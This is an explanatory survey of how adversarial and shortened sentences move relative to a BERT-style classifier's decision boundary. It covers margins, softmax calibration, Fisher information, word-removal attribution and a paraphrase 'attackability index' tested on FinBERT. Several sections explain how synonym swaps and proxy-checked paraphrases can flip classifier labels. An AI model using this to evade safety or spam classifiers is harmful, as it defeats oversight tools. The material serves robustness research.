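# How altered and shortened sentences move relative to a text classifier's decision boundary

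## Sentence vectors, decision boundaries and two ways to change a sentence

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Chatbots can also classify text, but they typically take half a second to five seconds to respond, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026). The faster models are better suited to tasks such as flagging spam, screening for safety and routing requests.

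Researchers often probe a text classifier by altering a sentence and checking whether the predicted label changes. They tend to interpret the results using two geometric ideas. One is that a sentence altered to fool the classifier lands just past the decision boundary between two labels. The other is that a sentence moves towards that boundary as it loses its words one at a time, while the probability of its original label falls. Testing either idea requires defining the boundary and the space it lies in.

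### From a film review to a label

"The beautiful images and solemn words" is a fragment of a favourable film review that Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz discuss in *Robust Infidelity* (2023). It comes from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews that human readers marked for sentiment. Wang, Singh and colleagues made SST-2 part of a set of language tests in *GLUE* (2018), with 67,000 sentences for training and 1,800 for testing. The dataset is still used, and *DecisionRobust* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of resistance to attack.

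Suppose the classifier uses BERT, the encoder that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. The model gives each token a vector, its word embedding, and adds information about the token's position. In the smaller version of BERT, these vectors pass through 12 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens, on both sides, so "solemn" next to "words" gets a different vector from "solemn" next to "funeral".

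The last layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token, but a classifier needs a single vector for the whole sentence. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one, called the sentence representation, which the classification layer reads. BERT usually keeps only the final vector of the classification token; another common method is to average the token vectors. Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning, the further training on labelled examples that adapts BERT to a task. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the classification layer together, so the arrangement of sentences in the vector space depends on the task.

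The classification head is the last layer or layers, which turn the sentence representation into one raw score, or logit, per class. For BERT on SST-2, the head is a single layer with 768 weights for each of the two classes, "positive" and "negative". Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2.4 and −2.3 become 99.1 and 0.9 percent. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. For the fragment about beautiful images, Crothers and colleagues report 99.1 percent for "positive", so the label is "positive".

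Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to a label. After a sentence is changed, the probability of its original label may drop to 10 percent while the label the model now predicts has a probability of 90 percent, so "high confidence" in a study could refer to the probability of either label.

### The decision boundary

If sentence representations had two dimensions instead of 768, each sentence would be a dot on a sheet of paper, and a one-layer head for two classes would divide the sheet with a straight line. Dots on one side would be labeled "positive" and dots on the other "negative". For a dot exactly on the line, the logits would tie and softmax would return 50 percent for each class. This line is the decision boundary, which is more generally the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie. The margin is the shortest (perpendicular) distance from a sentence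 representation to the boundary. With two classes and a one-layer head, confidence in the current label rises steadily as the margin grows.

In the full space the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) use this hyperplane in their theory in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, and they point out that only the head has to be linear. The encoder before it can transform the text in any way. A head with several layers can also produce a curved boundary. In *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) used both a single linear layer on top of fine-tuned BERT and, for most datasets, a three-layer head on a frozen encoder. A flat boundary fits the fine-tuned models but only approximates the ones with frozen encoders.

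### The space in which a sentence is "near"

"Near the boundary" can refer to at least four spaces, and distances in one do not carry over to another.

Text is discrete. An attacker can count the words that differ between two sentences, but no sentence lies halfway between one containing "vote" and the same sentence with "election" in its place. Word embeddings form a continuous space, where a word's vector can be moved slightly in any direction, though most points reached this way correspond to no word. The embeddings then pass through the hidden layers. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025), a study of alternative pooling methods, explains that the classification token has a vector at each of the 12 layers and that normally only the final one feeds the head. That final vector is the sentence representation, and its space is where the margin defined above exists.

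Distance to the decision boundary is simpler to define for images, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at an input as the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the label. This is also a distance to the boundary, but it is measured in the input space and has no direct equivalent for text.

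The mismatch between spaces makes some attacks possible. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse paraphrases that stay close to the original sentence in one embedding model's space but move far enough in the target classifier's space to cross its decision boundary. Whether such a paraphrase counts as a small change depends on which space is used to measure it.

Published studies measure different things, so their results must be compared with care. Roberts and colleagues use the classification token's vector. Crothers and colleagues average the token vectors of the second-last layer, which the head of a standard BERT classifier does not read directly. Their distances therefore show how unusual a sentence has become for the network, but not how close it is to a change of label. The attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee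 and Elawady, 2026) tracks the difference between the two classes' scores instead of a distance. This logit gap, like the margin, is zero at the boundary, but it has no fixed unit of length and cannot be compared directly between models.

### Swapping words and keeping the meaning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that its meaning and correct label stay the same but the model's prediction changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require the classifier's output to change and a similarity score between the old and new sentences to stay above a threshold. They also want people to give both sentences the same label and to find the new one natural.

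In one case, the program TextFooler altered a hostile review that read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The review was still clearly negative, but the classifier, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word, changed its label from negative to positive.

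A similarity score cannot guarantee that an altered sentence keeps its correct label, so this needs checking. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 attacked film reviews mixed in with the originals, and the labels of the two versions agreed 92 percent of the time. In the other 8 percent, either the readers were inconsistent or the rewriting had changed the sentiment. If the sentiment changed, a new prediction is not a mistake. Any statistic about where adversarial examples fall relative to the decision boundary probably includes a few sentences whose sentiment changed.

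Attackers do more than replace words with synonyms. Roberts and colleagues examine a negative review to which an attacker had added a random web address, leaving the opinion unchanged. Other attackers now rewrite whole sentences. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes how Turetken and Leippold prompted a general-purpose language model for paraphrases that mislead classifiers of financial news.

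### Taking words away

A reduced input is a sentence with words deleted or masked one at a time. Deleting a word shortens the sentence and moves every later word one position earlier. Masking replaces the word with a placeholder token, so the sentence keeps its length and the other words keep their positions.

Neither masking nor deletion yields an ordinary sentence. BERT is first trained to predict hidden words, and this procedure selects 15 percent of the tokens and replaces 80 percent of those with a mask token. But the mask token does not appear during fine-tuning, a mismatch that Devlin and colleagues list as a drawback. Crothers and colleagues instead use the token for unknown words as their placeholder. Heavily masked sentences and the fragments left by deletion are therefore likely to be out of distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

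The review fragment from SST-2 shows both methods side by side. Crothers and colleagues removed its words in order of their contribution to the prediction, largest first. Each row below has one more word removed than the row above it.

| Word removed | Probability of "positive", masking (%) | Probability of "positive", deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
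| images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| the | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

The label stays positive throughout. After three removals, masking has lowered confidence by 27 points and deletion by only 11, although the same words are gone. The probability then rises again, until the single remaining word, "words", is classified as positive at about 95 percent. One fragment is not enough to establish a general pattern, but this one does not move steadily towards the boundary.

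The order in which words are removed changes what the experiment tests. Taking out the most important words first removes the apparent evidence for the label as fast as possible. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead removed the least important word at each step for as long as the prediction held. This often left one or two words that meant nothing to human readers.

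Two of the datasets in their experiments, SNLI and SQuAD, are common in this field. SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), has 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport." SQuAD has 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model has to mark the text that answers each question. Feng and colleagues shortened only the hypothesis or the question, so the model still had the complete premise or passage in addition to the few words that remained.

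### How to score a word

Both orders of removal require ranking the words by importance, a score for how much each word contributes to the prediction. There are two main ways to compute this score.

Leave-one-out is the more literal measure. It is the probability of the original label for the full sentence minus its probability when the word is deleted. In the table, deleting "beautiful" lowers the probability of "positive" from 99.1 to 98.6 percent, so the word's leave-one-out importance is 0.005. That is very small for the top-ranked word, and much less than the 8.4 points lost when "solemn" is deleted after the other two. The effect of deleting a word depends on which words remain. Scores can also be negative. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) examines the effects of erasing words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden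 units. It reports that a network did better on the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" when the word "skip" was erased.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every word, while the gradient gives scores for all the words with one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient measures how fast the model's output would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly. Its dot product with the embedding estimates how much the output would drop if the embedding shrank to zero. This estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, which is generally not true in a deep network, though Feng and colleagues report that it picked the same words for removal as leave-one-out. Crothers and colleagues use a refinement called integrated gradients, which adds up gradients at a series of points between a zero vector and the actual embedding. They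 rank the words once, before removing any, whereas Feng and colleagues choose the least important word again at every step.

### Two claims about movement

The claim that adversarial examples land just across the boundary from their original class is stated most clearly in work on images. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes an attack as a tiny step towards the boundary followed by an equally tiny step beyond it. The same intuition exists for text because a program like TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, but it replaces whole words, and changing one word may move a sentence a long way. If sentences that fool the classifier always sat close to the boundary, low confidence would be a warning sign, and anyone looking for attacks could begin with the uncertain cases.

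The claim that reduced inputs move towards the boundary and lower the classifier's confidence in the original label assumes that words are evidence, so removing them should bring the classes closer to a tie. The architecture does not guarantee this, because the encoder still assigns a vector to a sentence with no words left, and that vector may lie deep inside one class.

Many methods for explaining a classifier depend on how shortened sentences move relative to its decision boundary, because they measure a word's importance by what happens when it is removed. A user sees a heat map that highlights the words whose removal lowers confidence most, and takes it to show the model's reasons. If confidence stays high after informative words are removed, the map will understate their importance. If the label flips because the damaged sentence resembles nothing in the training data, the map will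 attribute to the removed word an effect caused by the damage.

The two can be hard to separate, as an example from Crothers and colleagues shows. They used an item from AG News, a collection of news items in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The item began "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote", and BERT correctly labelled it world news. Masking "vote" changed the label to business news, but so did replacing "vote" with "election". From the masking result alone, one would usually conclude that "vote" made the item world news.

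## How position relative to the boundary fixes label and confidence

With a one-layer classification head, the position of a sentence representation determines both the label and the confidence. Such a head is affine, meaning that each logit is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates plus a constant called the bias. The resulting formulas show how far the two claims about altered and shortened sentences hold by mathematics alone.

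### Distance and confidence with two classes

Write h for the sentence representation. Classes a and b have weight vectors w_a and w_b and biases b_a and b_b. The logit of class a is w_a·h + b_a, where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Only the difference between the two logits matters for the label:

s = (w_a − w_b)·h + b_a − b_b

This score s is the signed logit gap. It is positive where class a has the higher logit, negative where class b does, and zero on the decision boundary.

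A step of length t taken directly against the weight difference w_a − w_b lowers the score by t × ‖w_a − w_b‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A step of the same length in any other direction lowers it by less. The shortest route to the boundary therefore runs along the weight difference, and dividing the score by ‖w_a − w_b‖ gives its length:

signed distance = ((w_a − w_b)·h + b_a − b_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖

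The size of this number is the margin and its sign gives the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from the same formula to search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

The same score, s, also determines confidence. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the confidence in class a is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the signed distance from the boundary times ‖w_a − w_b‖.

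This made-up example applies the formulas in two dimensions. Let class a be "positive", let the weight difference be (3, 4), of length 5, and let the biases cancel. A favourable review at h = (0.6, 0.3) has a score of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.0. It lies 0.6 from the boundary, and the confidence in "positive" is 0.953. The table shows where the review might move when someone replaces a word or removes words one after another.

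| Version of the review | h | Score | Signed distance | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (0.6, 0.3) | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.953 |
| one word replaced | (0.1, −0.15) | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0.426 |
| one word removed | (0.4, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.832 |
| two words removed | (0.25, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.721 |
| three words removed | (0.5, 0.3) | 2.7 | 0.54 | 0.937 |

The replacement moves the review just across the boundary. The first two removals move it closer to the boundary, and the third moves it most of the way back.

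How a move affects the score depends on its direction as well as its length. Adding (0.8, −0.6) to the original vector moves it by 1.0, which is more than its distance to the boundary, but the score stays at 3.0 because the move is parallel to the boundary. In a space of 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are parallel to the boundary, so a sentence's vector can change a lot without affecting the prediction.

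Confidence also falls unevenly as a vector moves toward the boundary. Halfway between the original review and the boundary, the score is 1.5 and the confidence is 0.818. Confidence drops by 13.5 percentage points over the first half of the distance and 31.8 over the second, so a small drop in the confidence of a confident prediction can mean the vector has moved a long way.

### Three or more classes, and curved heads

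With more than two classes, a label's region has several flat faces, one for each rival class that borders it. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the boundary as the points where classes tie for the highest logit, so a tie between the second and third classes does not count. The margin is the smallest value found by dividing the logit gap to each rival by the length of the corresponding weight difference.

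The nearest face of the decision boundary is not always the one shared with the runner-up class. Suppose the example has a third class, c, whose weight difference from class a is (8, −6), with a bias difference of 0.5. At the original review, the logit gap between a and c is 3.5 and the gap between a and b is 3.0, so b is the runner-up. But (8, −6) has length 10, so the boundary with c is 3.5/10 = 0.35 away, while the boundary with b is 0.6 away.

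Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study FinBERT, a three-class classifier of financial sentiment with a single affine layer as its head. They reduce it to two classes by comparing the predicted class with the class that has the smallest logit gap to it. In the example above, their rule would select class b and return a margin of 0.6, so the rule can overstate the distance to the nearest boundary.

Confidence is a poorer guide to position with three classes than with two. With two classes, a tie always occurs at 50 percent, but with three, a tie for first place can occur anywhere between 33 and 50 percent. An input with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent is on the boundary, while one with 45, 27.5 and 27.5 percent is inside a class, although its top probability is lower. A study that plots only the probability of the original label cannot show which of these inputs is on the boundary.

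When a head with several layers bends the boundary, no single formula gives the distance to it. The usual approximation replaces the weight difference with the gradient of the logit gap at the current point, which treats the boundary as flat nearby. DeepFool computes this flat approximation, moves to it, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change, though they believe the changes it finds are close to the smallest.

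A single approximation can be badly wrong. Suppose an extra layer passes the example's score through the tanh function, which levels off at 1 and −1. The boundary doesn't move, so the original review is still 0.6 away from it. But the function is almost flat at that point, so the gradient is tiny and the estimated distance is about 20. These estimates are most reliable for sentences already near the boundary.

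### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are correct. Neural classifiers are generally overconfident, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026). The most popular remedy is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to deep networks. The method multiplies every logit by the same positive number, β, the inverse of the temperature. Developers usually choose the β that gives the lowest cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, on labelled examples set aside for the purpose.

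Multiplying the logits by β multiplies both the score and the length of the weight difference by β, so their ratio, the signed distance, stays the same. The confidence for the original review drops from 0.953 to 0.646 with β = 0.2 and rises to 0.998 with β = 2, but the review stays 0.6 from the boundary and keeps its label. As β approaches zero, the classes become equally likely, and as β grows, the top class's probability approaches 1.

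A confidence of 0.95 in one model and 0.65 in another may correspond to the same position relative to the boundary. Raw margins are not comparable across models either, because the scale of the representation space is arbitrary. If an encoder's vectors were all ten times longer and the head's weights ten times smaller, every probability would stay the same but every margin would be ten times larger. A margin is informative when compared with another length from the same space, such as the typical distance between two sentences.

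Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a label. Matrix scaling, a more general correction, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. It can favour one class over another, which moves the boundary.

### Why predictions are most sensitive at the boundary

A step of 0.05 towards the boundary lowers the original review's confidence by 1.3 percentage points. The same step from the boundary lowers it by 6.2 points. Fisher information quantifies how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the vector moves. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability, with each class weighted by its probability.

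For a softmax layer, Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the Fisher information matrix as

G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W contains one row of weights per class, p is the list of class probabilities and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Mabrok applies the formula to the choice of the next word in a language model, but the algebra is the same for a classification head. With two classes, and with p now standing for the probability of class a, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)(w_a − w_b) and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p(w_a − w_b). Squaring the lengths of the two gradients and averaging them with weights p and 1 − p gives

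Fisher information = p(1 − p) × ‖w_a − w_b‖²

This is the matrix's only non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along w_a − w_b, perpendicular to the boundary. Moves parallel to the boundary do not change the probabilities. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the information peaks at the boundary. In the example, the information is 1.13 for the original review, 6.11 after the word replacement and 6.25 on the boundary.

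Measurements on trained networks agree with the formula. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) examines a network that distinguishes two kinds of particle jets and finds that the Fisher matrix is largest along the line where the network gives each kind a probability of one half. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives the same perpendicular direction for a boundary between two categories that is far from any other boundary.

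Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to text in *Geometry matters*, using the largest eigenvalue to score how fragile a prediction is. On real reviews, this score correlates moderately with how easily the label flips. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small move v, this divergence is proportional to vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix.

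The eigenvalue measures distance to the boundary imperfectly when researchers compute it at earlier layers of the network. There, the gradient of the score replaces the fixed weight difference, and it varies between sentences. A high eigenvalue can mean that a sentence is near the boundary or that the score changes steeply at that point. Changing the temperature also changes the eigenvalue, without moving the boundary.

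### Where an attack stops

Whether adversarial examples land just across the boundary depends heavily on when the attack stops. DeepFool halts as soon as the label changes, as *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes. In the example, the shortest path takes the review from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.24, −0.18), which lies exactly on the boundary. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2 percent to make sure the review crosses. The review ends up 0.012 beyond the boundary, with a confidence of 0.485 in the original label. DeepFool is designed to end just past the boundary, so it would do the same with any classifier that has a flat boundary, however robust or fragile.

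Someone attacking a text classifier cannot trim the last step in this way, because practical attacks try a finite list of candidate rewrites and each word replacement makes the sentence representation jump. If the representation was at distance m from a flat boundary before the final replacement, and that replacement moved it a distance L, it can end up at most L − m beyond the boundary. It reaches that limit only if it moves perpendicular to the boundary.

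The replacement in the table moved the vector by 0.673 from a starting distance of 0.6, so it could overshoot the boundary by at most 0.073, and it overshot by 0.06. A different word might have moved the vector by 1.2 straight towards the boundary. The search would still have stopped at its first flip, but the vector would have been 0.6 beyond the boundary and the classifier would have had 95.3 percent confidence in the wrong label. Stopping at the first flip therefore guarantees a position near the boundary only if single words move the vector by small amounts, which has to be measured.

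With two classes, confidence in the wrong label keeps rising as the vector moves further past the boundary, so an attack that maximises this confidence continues after the label flips and uses its entire allowance of change. If the allowance in the example were 1.2, the vector would finish at (−0.12, −0.66), again 0.6 beyond the boundary. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, reproduces images that people cannot recognise but that networks assign to a class with at least 99.6 percent certainty. The example's head would reach 99.6 percent certainty at a distance of 1.10 from the boundary.

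Image experiments show the difference between stopping rules. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of a fixed size, set here to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90 percent of the data. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average change was 4.7 percent of the length of the image vector with the fixed step and 0.19 percent with DeepFool. A step large enough for the hardest images is much larger than the others need. The same classifier can therefore yield adversarial examples close to their originals or far from them, although these distances are between images and do not measure the margin in the last layer.

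### Where a shrinking sentence goes

In one kind of classifier, the bag-of-words model, a sentence drifts towards the boundary as it loses words, as expected. The model ignores word order, gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights to a bias. Removing a word that counts towards "positive" lowers the score by that word's weight, whatever else is in the sentence, and removing one that counts against "positive" raises the score by a fixed amount. When no words are left, the score equals the bias.

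Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, cannot simply add up a separate contribution from each word. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this for a simplified version without word positions in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. Attention combines information from different tokens by taking a weighted average, with weights that always add up to one. If a sentence consists of one word repeated, the vectors being averaged are identical, so the result is the same for any number of repetitions, whereas a sum would keep growing.

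They confirmed this with ordinary models that do encode word positions. They generated training data in which each word had a fixed weight and the weights determined the odds of each label. They trained several transformers on this data and fed them sequences that repeated the word "perfect". The transformers' output barely changed as the sequence grew, while simple fully connected networks learned the upward trend.

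Their proposed replacement for the additive model describes each word by two numbers: a value, which is the score the word would produce on its own, and an importance, which determines its share of the average. Let α be a word's share, v its value and s the score of the whole sentence. Removing the word redistributes its share among the others, and the score changes by

α(s − v) / (1 − α)

Removing a word lowers the score only if the word's value is above the current average. Suppose three equally important words have values of 5, 3 and 1, all favouring "positive". The score is their average, 3.0. Removing the weakest word raises the score to 4.0 and the confidence from 0.953 to 0.982, even though the sentence has lost positive evidence. A bag-of-words model with the same values as weights would add them instead, so its score would drop from 9 to 8.

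The formula only approximates a real network, but Leemann and colleagues found that it predicted the effect of removing up to ten random words with as much as 70 percent less error than the closest competing method. It also helps explain how "words", the last word left of the film review fragment, could receive about 95 percent confidence, since a word left alone contributes its full value instead of being averaged with others.

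Deleting every word from a sentence leaves only the special tokens, so all sentences end up as the same input and the same vector. Unless that vector lies exactly on the boundary, it belongs to one of the classes. With two classes, every sentence that starts in the other class must cross the boundary at some point during deletion. A sentence that starts in the same class as the vector need not cross, and may end up farther from the boundary than it started.

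Suppose the empty input in the example lies at (0.5, 0.3), where the confidence in "positive" is 0.937. The favourable review then returns almost to where it began. A negative review at (−0.6, −0.3) starts with a confidence of 0.953 in "negative" and ends with 0.063. An experimenter would therefore conclude that removing words hardly matters or that it reverses the prediction, depending on whether they tested only positive or only negative reviews.

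Masking leaves placeholders in the input, so its end point is different for each sentence length. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) wanted a blank input with an output near zero, and compared sequences made entirely of mask tokens with sequences of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space.

| Model output for | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
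|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| all padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

If these outputs are logit gaps, one mask token gives a confidence of about 80 percent and a hundred mask tokens give about 52 percent. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that the mask token is neutral because pre-training uses it in place of many different words. That explanation fits the long sequences better than the short ones, and many film review sentences are short.

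Nothing in ordinary training pushes the empty input towards the boundary, since the training data contain no empty sentences. Training on blank inputs would, because a model that learns from inputs without any information does best by predicting how common each class is, which means about 50 percent each when the classes are balanced. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes models retrained on fully masked film reviews, where only the length of the text was left to learn from. These models scored about the same as always guessing the most common label.

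Predictions on partly masked inputs can be biased as well. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blanking out regions of images changed how often a network predicted each class. In a vision transformer, dropping the image patches instead of blanking them out removed this shift. Deleting words from text is less clean because it also changes the positions of the remaining words.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show that masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan can change a classifier's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour is still visible. They also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions in which a placeholder replaced up to 90 percent of the words. They report that the severity of this missingness bias is strongly correlated with the fraction of the input removed.

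Their remedy applies matrix scaling to the logits without changing the network. The scaling is trained on masked inputs to reproduce the predictions for the same inputs unmasked. This often worked as well as retraining the network, or better, which suggests that masking moves many inputs in a similar direction and that shifting the boundary can compensate. Separate corrections for different masking rates worked better than a single one. A boundary that suits complete sentences may therefore be in the wrong place for sentences with half their words masked, and a temperature fitted to complete sentences cannot move it.

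## When a paraphrase or synonym can carry a sentence across the boundary

A sentence's margin alone does not show whether an acceptable rewording can move its representation across the boundary. Some researchers calculate how far a paraphrase could move the representation towards the boundary, while others try to prove that no permitted synonym can move it across.

### Two models measuring the same paraphrase

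Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari take the attacker's perspective and use two encoders. The target model is the classifier under attack, and the proxy model is a separate embedding model that the attacker uses to check whether a paraphrase has kept the original's meaning. The proxy model maps every sentence to a vector of length one, so the distance between two sentences depends only on the angle between their vectors. The attacker looks for the paraphrase that moves the target model's vector furthest while keeping the proxy distance from the original within a budget, η. A budget of 0.25, for example, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.969.

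Calculus relies on small steps, but paraphrases are separate points. The theory therefore describes changes in wording with u, a list of q numbers that can vary continuously, with the original sentence at u = 0. In one version, these numbers control a blend of words. The input at one position might be mostly "profit" with small shares of other words, and the network receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Most values of u correspond to no real sentence, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use the approximation only near the original.

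For small u, both models respond almost linearly. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each coordinate of a vector changes as each entry of u changes. With J_M for the target model and J_P for the proxy, a step u moves the target vector by about J_M u and the proxy vector by about J_P u. The squared lengths of these movements are

squared target movement = uᵀAu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M

squared proxy movement = uᵀBu, where B = J_PᵀJ_P

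The attacker must maximise uᵀAu while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². Doubling a step quadruples both quantities, so their ratio depends only on the step's direction. The largest possible ratio is the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B, which is the largest number λ for which some non-zero step u satisfies Au = λBu. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call this eigenvalue the local attackability index, λ*. It is the largest squared movement of the target vector per unit of squared meaning budget, so the target vector can move by at most η√λ*.

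Describing the same changes of wording in different coordinates alters A and B but not λ*. The index is unusable if some change of wording moves the target vector but not the proxy vector, because the ratio is then infinite. In their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to the diagonal of B so that a change in any direction uses some of the budget. This makes the result depend slightly on the coordinates, but they report stable values when they vary the constant a hundredfold.

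### From movement to a change of label

Only movement towards the boundary can change the label. Let w be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, scaled to length one. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary, so a step u changes the signed distance from the boundary by about wᵀJ_M u.

To find the largest change within the budget, rescale the coordinates to z = B^(1/2)u, so that every direction costs the same. The permitted steps now fill a ball of radius η, and the change in distance is the dot product of z with a fixed vector, B^(−1/2)J_Mᵀw. A dot product has its greatest size when the two vectors lie along the same line, so the maximum is η times the length of the fixed vector:

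largest movement towards the boundary = η√Σ_w, where Σ_w = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw

If γ is the margin, the linear model allows a change of label within the budget exactly when

η√Σ_w > γ

The adjusted margin, Z_w, is the margin divided by √Σ_w, and it is the smallest budget that brings the sentence to the boundary. A sentence far from the boundary can have a smaller Z_w than a closer one if paraphrases move it more easily toward the boundary.

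Movement towards the boundary is one component of the total movement, so Σ_w cannot exceed λ*. If η√λ* is no larger than the margin, a flip is impossible under the linear model, whatever the orientation of the boundary. If η√λ* is larger, a flip may be possible.

The encoder is nonlinear, so the linear estimate has an error, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call r. In the continuous model, a flip is certain if η√Σ_w exceeds γ + r and impossible if it is below γ − r. For small budgets, the bound on r grows with the square of the budget, so doubling the budget can quadruple the error.

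### A case in two dimensions

The made-up film review at h = (0.6, 0.3) is 0.6 from the boundary, and w is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose its wording can change in two ways. Making it one unit more formal moves the target vector by (8, −6), which has length 10, and the proxy vector by 1. Softening its adjectives by one unit moves the target vector by (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2, and the proxy vector by 0.5. If the two proxy movements are at right angles, then

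A = [100, 0; 0, 4] and B = [1, 0; 0, 0.25]

with semicolons separating the rows. The ratio of squared movements is 100 for formality and 4/0.25 = 16 for softening, so λ* is 100. But formality moves the review parallel to the boundary, because 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0. It contributes nothing to Σ_w, which is 16.

| Budget η | Largest movement | Largest movement towards the boundary | Smallest signed distance within the budget |
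|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

With a budget of 0.10, more formal wording can move the review by 1.0 without changing its score. Softening the adjectives moves it by only 0.4 but lowers the score from 3.0 to 1.0. The label changes once the budget passes 0.15, the review's adjusted margin.

Someone who knew only λ* could guarantee the label up to a budget of 0.6/10 = 0.06. Between 0.06 and 0.15 the label still cannot change, but λ* alone is not enough to prove it. If the boundary were the same distance away but in the direction that the formal rewording moves the review, any budget above 0.06 would be enough to change the label.

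### The test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier, with a small Sentence-BERT model as the proxy. They drew 200 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of labelled economic and financial sentences, choosing only from those whose labels all annotators agreed on. They kept the 190 that FinBERT classified correctly.

The continuous stand-in has two versions. The soft-token version blends words from the vocabulary along 32 random directions for each sentence. The other version covers 185 of the sentences and uses real paraphrases from the attack by Turetken and Leippold, with a median of 35 per sentence. In this version, each entry of u stands for one paraphrase. The linear model can freely add and subtract the movements of different paraphrases, although the combination may not correspond to any actual sentence.

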